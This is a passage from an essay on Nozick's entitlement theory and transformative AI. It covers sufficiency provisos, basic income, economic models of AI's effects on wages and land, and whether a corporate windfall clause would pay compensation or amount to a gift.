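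The philosopher Fabian Wendt defends a minimum that no one may fall below, which he calls the sufficiency proviso. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso* summarises his argument. He holds that there should be private property because people pursue projects, and almost every project requires things they can count on keeping. But someone without enough resources cannot live as a project pursuer, so a libertarian who accepts this reason for property must also care that everybody has enough. On this view, the worker in the example should get 10 and the neighbour 40.

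Wendt's minimum is met if people can come to own enough through work, trade or gifts, even if they cannot appropriate anything themselves. It applies only if it can be provided without defeating the purpose of private property, and he admits that people will disagree about when providing it would defeat that purpose. A welfare state or a basic income might provide it, but he does not rule out that an anarchist society could.

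Wendt (2022), in *The Project Pursuit Argument for Self-Ownership and Private Property*, applies the proviso to the practice of private property as a whole, not to particular appropriations. He treats property as a convention that people can justify only if it meets this standard. The application to AI that follows is a reconstruction from his view. It would not matter whether a developer had taken land, text or anything else from the common. If AI left many people below 40, society would have to change its property rules, perhaps by taxing the owners of AI, even if every developer had acted justly. But a developer would not owe more than other wealthy owners merely because its product had lowered the worker's wage.

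Libertarians could also add a minimum without changing the proviso. *Three Types of Sufficientarian Libertarianism* describes two ways to do this. They could hold that a distribution in which everyone has enough is morally better, or they could give people modest welfare rights. The paper prefers to build the minimum into the proviso. The first way might make it good for an AI developer to share its gains without making sharing a duty of justice. Welfare rights would conflict with the property rights that libertarians want to protect. The proviso avoids that conflict because meeting the minimum is a condition of having those property rights.

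Libertarian critics argue in *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* that Wendt's case for this result fails as it stands. In reply, *Caring about Projects, Responsibility, and Rights* denies that he derives rights from their good consequences or relies on too strong an idea of caring about people. Another critic argues in *Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* (2024) that Wendt's reasoning should lead him to demand more than a minimum. If property matters because it lets people pursue projects, it is hard to see why 40 should be enough when someone with 60 could pursue more of them.

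Nozick could reject the first step. He might agree that property is valuable because people have lives to lead, but deny that others must provide what a person needs to lead one. So Wendt's floor is a rival to Nozick's theory, though it keeps much of that theory's respect for property. An argument that relies on the floor is no longer based on Nozick's own premises.

### The libertarian case for a basic income

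A basic income is a regular payment that the government makes to everyone, whether or not they work. *Property Rights, Coercion, and the Welfare State* (Zwolinski 2015) argues that the best libertarian defence of property supports one. *The Libertarian Case for a Basic Income Guarantee* (Rodgers and Rodgers 2016) describes Zwolinski's reasoning as a direct argument from the proviso. On this argument, a system of private property is just only if it does not leave people worse off in the relevant way, and a basic income ensures that it doesn't.

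In the example, a payment of 10 to everyone would keep anyone who could have lived on 10 from falling below that level, even if AI left them with no wage. It would raise the worker's income to 40 but leave the neighbour with 10, which is enough to survive but not to live decently. A basic income that keeps people at Nozick's baseline could therefore be much smaller than one that gives everybody enough to live decently. In *Classical Liberalism and the Basic Income*, Zwolinski (2012) expected a classical liberal version to be smaller than what the left wants, and he doubted that the case for it would succeed in the end.

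The payment would also go to many people who have no claim under Nozick's proviso, including the worker who earns 30. Mises Wire objects that the proviso would almost never limit property, so it is unclear how Zwolinski gets from there to a payment for everyone. He could answer that no government can work out what each citizen would have had on open land, and that paying everyone is the surest way to reach those below their baseline. But this is an argument about administration, and it is strong only if many people are likely to fall below their baseline.

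Rodgers and Rodgers object that, to raise the money, the government would have to seize property from its legitimate owners and in effect force some people to work for others. The reply to the first complaint is that owners subject to the proviso, like the subjects of the king in Vallentyne's story, never had an unconditional title. This reply works better for land and minerals than for wages. A nurse has not taken anything out of common use by earning her wages, so a follower of Nozick would have more reason to accept a tax on natural resources than a tax on earnings.

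In *Is a Basic Income Permissible?* (Cato Unbound, 2014), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that because a basic income violates rights, it would have to prevent something many times worse, and that producing somewhat more freedom overall is not enough. His objection assumes that people fully own what the tax takes, which a defender of the proviso denies.

Zwolinski has another argument that does not depend on a baseline. According to Econlib, he points out that today's distribution of property is in many ways the product of uncompensated past thefts. This is a case for rectification, and Nozick left room for something like it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nozick suggested that governments might have to make rough payments to groups whose members had probably lost from past injustice, and tax groups whose members had probably gained. The worker might receive such a payment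 even if AI had never cut their wage, and a developer would owe more only if it had gained more from the injustice.

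## Could transformative AI leave people worse off by these measures?

The running example assumes that AI cuts the worker's income from 60 to 30, but economists disagree about whether AI will lower wages at all. Most of their answers come from models, whose results depend on their assumptions. There are fewer measurements because AI has not been in wide use for long, and forecasts of very low wages are personal judgements.

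### How a machine can raise a wage or lower it

Suppose a worker spends half of each day drafting a report and the other half checking it, and each report sells for $200. If a machine takes over the drafting, the worker can check two reports a day, which bring in $400, less what the machine costs. The machine complements the worker, because it makes the worker's time more valuable. But if a better machine can also check reports for $50 each, it becomes a substitute, and no employer will pay the worker more than $100 a day to check two.

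So far, automation has mostly raised wages because there was always work left that only people could do. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that each time the share of such tasks halves, people can put twice as much work into each one that remains. They expect further automation to raise wages at first for the same reason.

Measurements support this account of the past. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to change that. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* stresses that, by most estimates, capital replaces labour much less easily than their argument requires. But those estimates are weak evidence about machines that could run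 without people, because they describe machines that needed human operators.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled how the economy might move from one situation to the other. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. In their model, production requires many small tasks, and machines can do more of them each year. Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each task machines can do than labour for each task they can't. If automation runs too far ahead of investment, some people have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and they are paid no more than it would cost to use a machine. With the paper's starting values, this would happen once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks, if the stock of capital did not grow in the meantime.

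Korinek and Suh simulated four futures. If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise at roughly the same rate. If AI can do every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before then. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, AI automates many tasks quickly but some hard ones remain. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

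In the model, the collapse leaves wages at about 36 per cent of their starting level, so a worker who earned 60 would earn about 21. This figure isn't reliable. Trammell and Korinek show that a similar model could fit the same data but give a different final wage, because nobody can observe separately how much technology adds to labour and to capital.

Even machines that could do everything people do might not lower wages. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their earlier level once investors have provided enough equipment for the larger workforce. If they have different skills, existing workers gain as a group, though some lose.

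Wages can still fall if robots draw investment away from the tools that people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, robots work alone in one sector and people work with equipment in another. If equipment earns a third of the income in the people's sector, wages will fall unless technology that helps people improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

### Could workers simply trade with one another?

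Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer, because they could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and live as they did before.

Suppose the average wage was 60 before AGI and has since fallen to 50. A thousand workers with a typical mix of skills could leave for the zone and produce 60 each, as they did before. The rest of the economy would lose only 50 for each of them, so total output would rise. But Restrepo assumes competitive markets, which already get as much output as possible from the available workers and computers, so this gain is impossible and the average wage can't have fallen below 60.

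In the same model, a person's wage depends on how much computing power it would take to replace them. Computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. At those figures, eight billion people would earn less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income, even though their wages had not fallen. An egalitarian would object, but Nozick would not, because a smaller share of a larger total makes nobody worse off.

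Other economists think workers would remain more important than Restrepo predicts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what AI produces, and that the cost of checking will limit growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that human work would persist if machines could never do some essential physical task. In either case, workers would probably also be better off than in Restrepo's model.

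But his result is about the average, and the proviso applies to each person separately. The average can stay at 60 while one worker falls from 60 to 30 and another rises to 90. Restrepo shows that when AI learns the last task a group of workers specialises in, their wage can drop suddenly. Translators could not recover by forming a zone of their own, because they would need farmers, builders and doctors to join them, and people who now earned 90 would have no reason to.

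The zone would also need equipment. Restrepo's workers start without any computing power and need only other workers. Korinek and Suh's workers already use machines, and when wages collapse in their model, the return on capital roughly triples. Workers who left for the zone would have to rent machines at the higher price, which is probably why the two models disagree.

### When land and energy run short

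Unlike machines, land can hardly be increased. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production depends on scarce resources other than labor, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He adds in a footnote that wages and income from land, combined, would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

But people do not own them equally. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. A tenant could lose a great deal while landlords gained even more.

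Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains the danger with a standard formula:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour (including the work of AI), K is capital, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1 and give each input's share of income. If labour and capital both increase n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the formula implies that wages change by a factor of n^−c and land rents by a factor of n^(1−c). The table applies this to a thousandfold increase, with land earning 5 per cent of income. The starting wage and rent are illustrative.

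| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage | $60,000 | about $42,500 |
| Yearly rent of one plot of land | $100 | about $70,800 |
| Plots the wage could rent | 600 | 0.6 |

The wage has fallen by less than a third measured in goods generally, but a thousandfold measured in land. If feeding one person takes a whole plot, the worker can no longer afford to eat. Better farming could prevent this. If a tenth of a plot could feed one person, the rent would be about $7,100, which the worker could easily pay.

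Such growth would also require output to rise about 700-fold, which would take about forty years at 18 per cent a year, the rate Korinek and Suh's model reaches after full automation. Scarce land would slow this growth.

Scarce resources could nevertheless hold wages down much sooner. Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earned 10 per cent of income, and reran the scenario in which machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year. Instead of rising for ever, wages peaked after about ten years, and labour stopped being scarce after twenty-five. The fixed resource makes each new machine less productive, so people stop investing enough to keep up with automation.

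Whether AI pushes up land prices also depends on how people spend what it saves them. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply, and shows that the price of the fixed good rises exactly when total spending on the automated good falls. Suppose a family buys 100 shirts a year at $10 each, and the price falls to $5. If they now buy 120, they spend $600 and have $400 more to bid for housing. If they buy 250, they spend $1,250 and have $250 less.

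Natural resources are not yet scarce enough to do much of this. According to Trammell and Korinek, they earn less than 5 per cent of income, a share that isn't noticeably rising, and human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect natural resources' share of income to rise to 100 per cent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but think it may stay low for a long time.

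An Epoch AI author guesses at about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. These are personal estimates. Trammell and Korinek give no odds on any scenario.

The Epoch AI article also answers an objection from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle implies that people could still find work, but it sets no lower limit on their wages. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence because workers would starve and the resulting shortage of labor would push wages back up. AI workers need only electricity and hardware, so they could keep working at wages too low for a human to live on.

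### Jobs, pay and prices so far

AI's effects on the labour market have so far been "relatively muted" in national data, according to Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. They cite a Census Bureau survey from late 2025 in which 18 per cent of American firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. They estimate that by mid-2026 about 14 per cent of tasks were within AI's reach and that people used it for roughly a tenth of that work, or about 1.4 per cent of all work, which may be too little to show up in national wages.

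Studies of individual workers have reached different results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots seemed useful and linked their answers to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up, and pay changed little.

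The results are compatible, because an average over workers of all ages can hide a loss among the youngest. But the payroll study compares occupations and is not an experiment, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall.

Korinek and colleagues offer scenarios for the years up to 2030 but attach no probabilities to them. In their model, AI affects only cognitive work, such as office, sales and professional jobs. The table shows how each scenario ends.

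| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, an office worker who would have earned 60 without AI earns about 53, and an electrician who would have earned the same earns about 80. Total labour income is 0.5 per cent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 per cent higher. People without work lose the most, and they include nearly one in five cognitive workers. In earlier waves of job loss, people who found new work typically took a pay cut of 10 to 20 per cent.

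The model leaves out land and advances in robotics, so it cannot show the squeeze Epoch AI describes. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The typical answers best fitted the substantial scenario, though these are expectations and may turn out to be wrong.

People also gain from AI as consumers, and these gains count because the proviso concerns whether a person is worse off on balance. Someone who used to pay $200 for a report may now pay much less, and many people get free translation, tutoring or help with a legal letter from a chatbot. GDP mostly leaves out what people do for themselves at home, and Korinek and colleagues put no value on AI's help with it, so their figures understate the benefits. If free AI services are worth 3 to the worker whose income fell from 60 to 30, their net loss is 27.

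But the goods that get cheaper may not be the ones people need most. *The Economics of Transformative AI* suggests that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. Someone could have free tutoring and still be unable to afford food.

### Which of these losses could breach the proviso?

Transformative AI could not leave most people worse off by these measures. Suppose AI replaces a worker and their wage falls to 21, as in Korinek and Suh's model. They still have more than twice the 10 that open land would have given them. Nozick also does not count income lost through competition as making someone worse off. A wage that fell because machines had become too expensive to rent would not count either, since nobody was ever free to use other people's machines.

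Even a wage of zero would not breach the proviso if good unowned land were still nearby, because the worker could live off it, as they could have if nobody had ever owned anything. They would have a claim only if other people's ownership kept them off the land and everything they received in exchange was worth less than 10. This could happen if demand from AI raised the price of land and energy until the worker could no longer buy what they once could have grown or gathered.

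That situation resembles Nozick's last water hole. The proviso's historical shadow would bind the landowners even if they had acquired their land justly and done nothing to cause the shortage. Applying the proviso to AI in this way is a reconstruction.

A defender of the owners could reply that a high price is just another result of competition, like losing customers to a cheaper rival. But the worker has lost the use of something they would otherwise have been free to use, so the proviso may limit its price, as it may limit the price of water.

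A stronger reply is that the baseline may be lower than 10. Eight billion people could not all live by hunting and gathering, so in a world without property many of them might have almost nothing. If so, hardly anyone could fall below the baseline, however expensive land became.

Epoch AI's forecast also covers only wages, and its author points out that people could still live well on dividends, government support or charity. If the worker's wage fell to 4 but they received a pension of 20, nobody would owe them anything under the proviso. The proviso therefore matters mainly for people who have no property or other support, and only if their income falls very far. Someone who began with an income of 60 would have to lose more than 83 per cent of it.

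### Who would owe the compensation?

If AI did push people below their baseline, the debt would come from owning scarce natural resources. As with equal shares of those resources, it would not fall mainly on AI developers. When AI companies bid up the price of land, most of the extra money goes to landowners. In the table above, the owner of one plot receives about $70,700 more in rent each year.

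Nozick gives no rule for dividing such a debt among many owners. Each owner's share could reasonably be proportional to the value of the natural resources they hold, excluding buildings and other improvements. If 100 million people were each $6,000 a year short of their baseline, the owners would owe them $600 billion a year. Natural resources earn at most about 5 per cent of gross world product, or $5.9 trillion, so the debt would take at least about a tenth of that income. The owners could probably afford more by then, since the shortfall would arise only if rents had risen.

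Economists have reached a similar conclusion by asking which taxes do least harm. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) look for ways to balance efficiency and fairness as AI replaces labour. According to a summary, they would heavily tax income from things in fixed supply, such as unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets. Trammell and Patel point out that taxing landlords does not reduce the amount of land, and that landlords can't move it abroad.

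Trammell and Patel think taxes on natural resources would be too small to limit inequality, because they could not raise more than the resources earn. This is not an objection for Nozick, since the proviso requires only that nobody fall below their baseline. He would have a harder time separating the value of land from the value of improvements such as irrigation, because owners would owe compensation only for what they had taken out of common use.

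Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Under that view, AI developers would owe much more. But computers, like Nozick's drug, were never a resource that everyone was free to use. Computing power may not stay scarce, either. Korinek and Suh expect it to earn very high returns for a while and then, once investors have built enough of it, no more than other capital.

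One could still object that AI developers ought to pay because their demand caused the shortage. Nozick forbids owners to use their property in ways that push others below the baseline, so the objection is partly right about a company that buys land and power plants for its data centres. Such a company would owe a share of the compensation, along with the other owners. If a few companies bought most of a region's farmland or energy supply, their share would be large.

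## If compensation is owed, would a windfall clause pay it?

An AI company that owed a share of this compensation and one that had signed a windfall clause would both be sending money to strangers. On an entitlement view, though, the first would be paying a debt to people it had left worse off, while the second would be sharing its good fortune as a gift.

### A gift or a debt

If AI makes a few companies enormously rich and leaves nobody below their baseline, the companies owe nothing under the proviso. Whatever they pledge is a gift, which Nozick would allow but not require. If AI does leave people below their baseline, the owners responsible must compensate them to keep a good title to their property, and the state may make them pay. That payment would not be a donation. So the proviso never seems to give a company a reason to sign a windfall clause, because the company either owes nothing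 or owes the money whether or not it signs.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe the clause both as compensation and as giving beyond what duty requires. They say in their summary that it could "compensate those rendered faultlessly unemployed" by new technology, and they hope it would make companies bear some of the harm that innovation does to the public. But when they explain why a company might prefer the clause to a tax, they call signing it "supererogatory", because a company wins more goodwill by giving than by obeying tax law. The same dollar can't be both, because if a company owes people compensation, paying them is no more generous than repaying a bank loan.

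They add that the public has paid for much of the basic research behind AI and for the education of its engineers, and should get some of this back. A follower of Nozick would ask what terms the public agreed to when it paid. American local governments that help build a sports arena sometimes write into the contract that the public must benefit if the owner later sells the team for a windfall. A government that funds AI research could ask for a similar condition, but it can't add one afterwards.

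*Democratising AI* (2023) places the clause between philanthropy, which can be inconsistent, and taxation, which may not capture enough of a monopoly's profits. The clause is between them in one respect, since a company chooses whether to sign but must pay once it has. However, the company owes the money to the distributor, not to people whom AI has harmed.

O'Keefe and colleagues cite a precedent that shows why it matters whether a payment is a gift or compensation. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque in 1946 to pay for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. If the money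 was a gift, he had the right to refuse it. But Europeans had taken Katanga by force, so on an entitlement view the Congolese probably had a claim to rectification, and nobody had the right to turn that down for them.

American company law also treats gifts and debts differently. In Delaware, where many large companies are registered, directors may make charitable donations of a reasonable size, and courts use the tax-deduction limit of 10 per cent of taxable income as a guide. Under the illustrative clause, a company with profits of 2 per cent of GWP would give away about 10.5 per cent of them, and companies with higher profits would give a larger share. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. Directors would not need this argument to pay compensation that the company already owed.

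### Five ways the clause misses the debt

A company's payment might still reach the right people in the right amount, whatever the company calls it. The table compares what the proviso would require with what the illustrative windfall function would produce.

| | Debt under the proviso | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone falls below their baseline | A signatory's profits pass 0.1% of GWP |
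| Amount | Enough to bring those people back to their baseline | A share of profits, fixed in advance |
| Recipients | The people who fell below | Whoever the distributor chooses, by default worldwide |
| Timing | For as long as the loss lasts | After each sufficiently profitable year |
| Payer | Mainly owners of scarce natural resources | Companies that signed |

A company could owe money under the clause without having harmed anyone. Suppose it uses AI to design medicines and materials and earns 2 per cent of GWP, or about $2.3 trillion on 2025 figures. Its customers benefit, wages keep rising and nobody comes close to falling below their baseline. The company would still owe the distributor about $245 billion for the year, although it would owe no compensation under the proviso.

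Compensation could also be owed when the clause requires no payment. Suppose thirty AI companies compete so fiercely that none earns more than $100 billion a year, which is below the roughly $117 billion at which payments begin. Between them they replace most office workers, while robot factories and data centres drive up the price of land until 100 million people can no longer buy what they could once have grown. Even if all thirty companies had signed the clause, none would pay anything. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI could cause unemployment without producing a windfall.

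The clause would pay the right amount only by coincidence. The company's $245 billion comes to about $30 each per year if shared among the world's 8.2 billion people, or a little over $1,200 each if shared among 200 million displaced workers. If 100 million people were each $6,000 a year short of their baseline, they would be owed $600 billion, and the payment would cover about two-fifths of that. A single signatory would have to earn roughly $4.1 trillion to cover it all. If only 10 million people were each $6,000 short, the company would pay about four times what they were owed.

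The payment also depends on how profits are divided among companies, which may have little to do with how much anyone has lost. Ten signatories that each earned 1 per cent of GWP would together make $11.7 trillion and give away about $105 billion. If one signatory earned the same $11.7 trillion, it would give away about $2.1 trillion, twenty times as much.

The distributor might also send the money to the wrong people. If it paid everyone in the world $30, the 200 million displaced workers would receive $6 billion in total, and the other $239 billion would go to people who had not lost their jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues think a universal basic income would be poorly aimed at the harms AI might do. They also cite GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which has found that preventing malaria and treating intestinal worms does more good per dollar than giving out cash.

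That is a strong argument about how to spend a gift, but someone who owes money to a neighbour can't settle the debt by giving it to a needier stranger. Some of the people a malaria charity helps may be below their baseline, if other people's property keeps them off land they could have lived on. But the charity doesn't choose them for this reason, and it would miss others with the same claim.

The loss might also come years before the profits. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, when AI companies might still be spending everything they earn on growth. O'Keefe and colleagues see delay as partly an advantage, because a payment due in forty years costs a company little today. But that payment doesn't help someone who can't afford food now. The delay should also worry the owners, because their title depends on paying compensation.

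Finally, the clause binds AI companies, but owners of land and other natural resources would probably owe most of the debt. If an AI company paid the whole $600 billion, the landowners would keep their higher rents and owe nothing, so the company would in effect have made them a gift.

AI companies would be the right ones to pay if they had taken something out of common use themselves. Vipra argues in *AI automation is enclosure* that they have, because gaps and defaults in the law let them enclose economically useful intellectual capacity, which puts large numbers of people out of work without compensation. Vipra draws on Thomas Paine, who held that landowners owed the community a ground rent, and proposes a similar rent on data. This is close to a complaint under the proviso, but Nozick would probably reply that workers still have their skills after a machine has learned them and have lost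 only customers. Still, a rent would fit a debt better than the windfall function does, because a company would start paying when it used the data.

Others who gain from AI would pay nothing under the clause. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers, makes others more productive and enriches the workers who build it most of all. Total output grows, but the growth can be less than the replaced workers lose in wages. To leave nobody worse off, a government would have to tax the people who build AI as well as companies' profits. This standard compares people's situations with life before AI, so it is much stricter than Nozick's. But the model includes a gain that the windfall function ignores, the pay of the people who build AI. A company that pays its engineers an extra $10 billion reduces its profits by $10 billion, and so reduces what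 it owes the distributor.

### Insurance against a breach

These comparisons assume we know whether anybody has fallen below their baseline. We don't yet, because economists disagree about wages and philosophers disagree about where the baseline lies. The strongest argument for the clause on an entitlement view starts from this uncertainty. A company that can't rule out owing a very large debt one day has reason to insure against it, and the best time to do so is before anyone knows whether the debt will arise. O'Keefe and colleagues use the language of insurance, but the argument from the proviso is a reconstruction.

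The promise costs little in expectation if a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars. If it succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year. They discount each payment by 10 per cent per year of delay, which brings the total cost down to about $65 billion in 2019. Multiplying by the 1 per cent chance gives an expected cost of about $649 million. That is roughly 60 per cent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year.

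The clause would also spare people from proving their claims. Under the proviso alone, a displaced worker might have to show what they could have earned on open land, which owners kept them off it, and each owner's share of the blame. Hardly anyone could do that, and by the time they tried, the company might be powerful enough to ignore the courts, a danger O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously. Under the clause, a distributor would need to show only that the company had signed the contract and made the profits.

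Companies often settle lawsuits without admitting wrongdoing, and a windfall clause could work the same way. If someone turned out to have a claim under the proviso, the payment would count towards it. Otherwise, it would be a gift. The company and its critics would not have to agree on a baseline first. This answers much of the dilemma, because a company can have a good reason to sign without knowing whether it will ever owe anything.

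Unlike ordinary insurance, which pays when the customer suffers a loss, the clause pays when the insurer gets rich, so it protects people only to the extent that the two happen together. There is some reason to think they would, since in Korinek and Suh's model the return on capital rises sharply when wages collapse. But high returns spread over thousands of companies would not trigger the clause. It applies only if one company captures an enormous share of them, and, as in the example of the thirty competitors, people could lose a great deal without that happening.

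Several changes would make the clause better insurance, most importantly replacing its profit trigger. An independent body could estimate how many people had a total income, including pensions and dividends, below an agreed level, and the signatories would have to pay whenever anyone fell below it. Their profits would determine only how they divided the bill.

If the companies wanted to keep a profit trigger as well, the distributor could pay people below the agreed level first and treat anything left over as a gift. Suppose the signatories paid in $245 billion. If the shortfall were $100 billion, the distributor would have $145 billion left to spend on malaria nets or anything else. If the shortfall were $600 billion, all $245 billion would go to people below that level, and owners would still owe them $355 billion.

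The fund would also need money before the loss occurred. Anthropic's proposed share fund would hold about $48 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation, enough to cover a $600 billion annual shortfall for about a month. But AI shares might be worth many times more in a future where AI had replaced most workers, so they suit this kind of insurance fairly well. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a related idea, a "Sovereign Automation Fund" that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to the public. It would take effect immediately, but they think buying large stakes would be expensive and directors would resist it.

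If the real danger were expensive land, shares in AI companies would not be enough, because the thirty competitors would make only modest profits while landowners grew rich. A fund that insured people against this should also own farmland and energy supplies, because these would gain value when people most needed help. It would be even better if the owners of such resources signed the clause themselves, since they would owe most of the compensation.

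The people with claims would need a way to insist on payment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that some or all individuals could have the right to challenge the distributor's management in court. This would be unusual for a charity but seems essential for a fund that pays debts. It would also help if the distributor could reliably collect from the companies, but the post *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that English law does not offer satisfactory remedies if a developer fails to comply.

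With all of these changes, the windfall function would do little more than divide the cost among the signatories. A follower of Nozick could accept such a fund as a prudent way to prepare for a debt, but the proviso doesn't require the fund, and an owner who is confident that nobody will fall below their baseline may decline to contribute.

### Giving when rivals might not

If that owner is right, the clause can only be justified as a gift. In a footnote, Nozick asks whether compassion should temper justice and answers, "Not by the guns of the state." He held much the same position at the end of his life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his last book, *Invariances* (2001), he describes several layers of ethics and would let a society enforce only one, a set of rights not to be treated in certain ways.

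Nozick takes seriously the worry that people who favour giving will not give unless the state makes everybody do it. In chapter 8 he imagines a compulsory scheme that everyone supports, in which each rich person sends a monthly money order to a poor person they have never met. He then asks why anyone would stop if the government no longer compelled them, since each money order would help its recipient as much as before.

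Perhaps a gift achieves less when others stop giving. A family may struggle to escape poverty while all its neighbours are poor, so helping one household may work only if other people help the rest. Or perhaps giving is a greater sacrifice when others keep their money, because donors may feel like "suckers" and fall behind those people in competing for something they all want. Nozick is less sympathetic to donors who care only about abolishing poverty entirely, because he thinks reducing an evil from two cases to one matters as much as reducing it from one to none.

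Nozick's solution is for donors to sign a contract in which each agrees to give if the others do. A few people might refuse, and nobody may force them, since they are entitled to what they own. He suggests persuading the others to ignore the holdouts. Leading American companies did something similar in the 1960s and 1970s, when they belonged to an informal "5 percent club" whose members gave that share of their pre-tax earnings to charity.

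AI companies that sign a windfall clause have more to fear from companies that refuse than Nozick's donors have from people who refuse to give. Thousands of donors can easily ignore a handful of refusers, but if there are only five leading developers, one that refuses might end up with the entire market. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would prefer companies that had not promised away part of their profits, so the more generous companies might lose to their competitors. They suggest paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on profits.

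Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, looked for conditions under which companies would gain by joining a windfall clause. They adapted an earlier model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's safe win depends on "enmity". If enmity is 0.5, a rival's safe win is worth 0.5.

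When all firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the next firm divided by enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, so a disaster is more likely than not.

Under a windfall clause, the winner gives away part of the prize. How much worse off this leaves the winner depends on the firms' attitude toward the recipients, which Bova and colleagues call "donation enmity". If donation enmity is 0.2, every firm values a donated dollar at 80 cents, whoever donated it. The losers therefore benefit from the winner's donation, so losing is less bad and the firms have less reason to cut corners. The table applies the model's formulas to this example.

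| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected value to the winner | Expected value to a loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In the model, pledging to give away almost two-thirds of the prize more than doubles the winner's expected value, because without the pledge there would probably be no prize. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which is essentially Nozick's contract. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that agreements between competitors, even to give money away, can attract antitrust scrutiny.

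Bova and colleagues also consider firms that must decide before they know who is ahead. In a typical case, with two firms and enmity of 0.5, both gain by pledging the entire windfall if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. They will accept recipients they like less when the race is more dangerous, for example because more firms have entered. The model suggests that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning their positions, although the leader would like to weaken it.

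These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions that a company can't earn a windfall without risking a disaster and that every firm would lose everything in a disaster. If a company could become extremely rich without that risk, it would lose the main benefit of joining. The model also assumes that there is only one winner and that the winner keeps its promise.

The argument works better for gifts than for compensation. Firms gain more from joining when they like the recipients, so designers of a clause have reason to let firms influence where the money goes. But a company that owes compensation can't choose whom it owes. If the people below their baseline were strangers on another continent, the company might value payments to them much less than grants to medical research at home, and might then refuse to sign.

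Even if the clause is treated as a gift, it may not attract the company that matters most. In the model, a company whose lead is at least as large as its enmity is already completely safe, so the pledge can't make it safer. If such a company knew its position and pledged 65.2 per cent of the prize to recipients with a donation enmity of 0.2, the value of winning would fall from 1 to 0.87. It would be better off refusing, and on Nozick's view nobody may force it to sign.

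## Is a windfall pledge voluntary in the sense the entitlement view demands?

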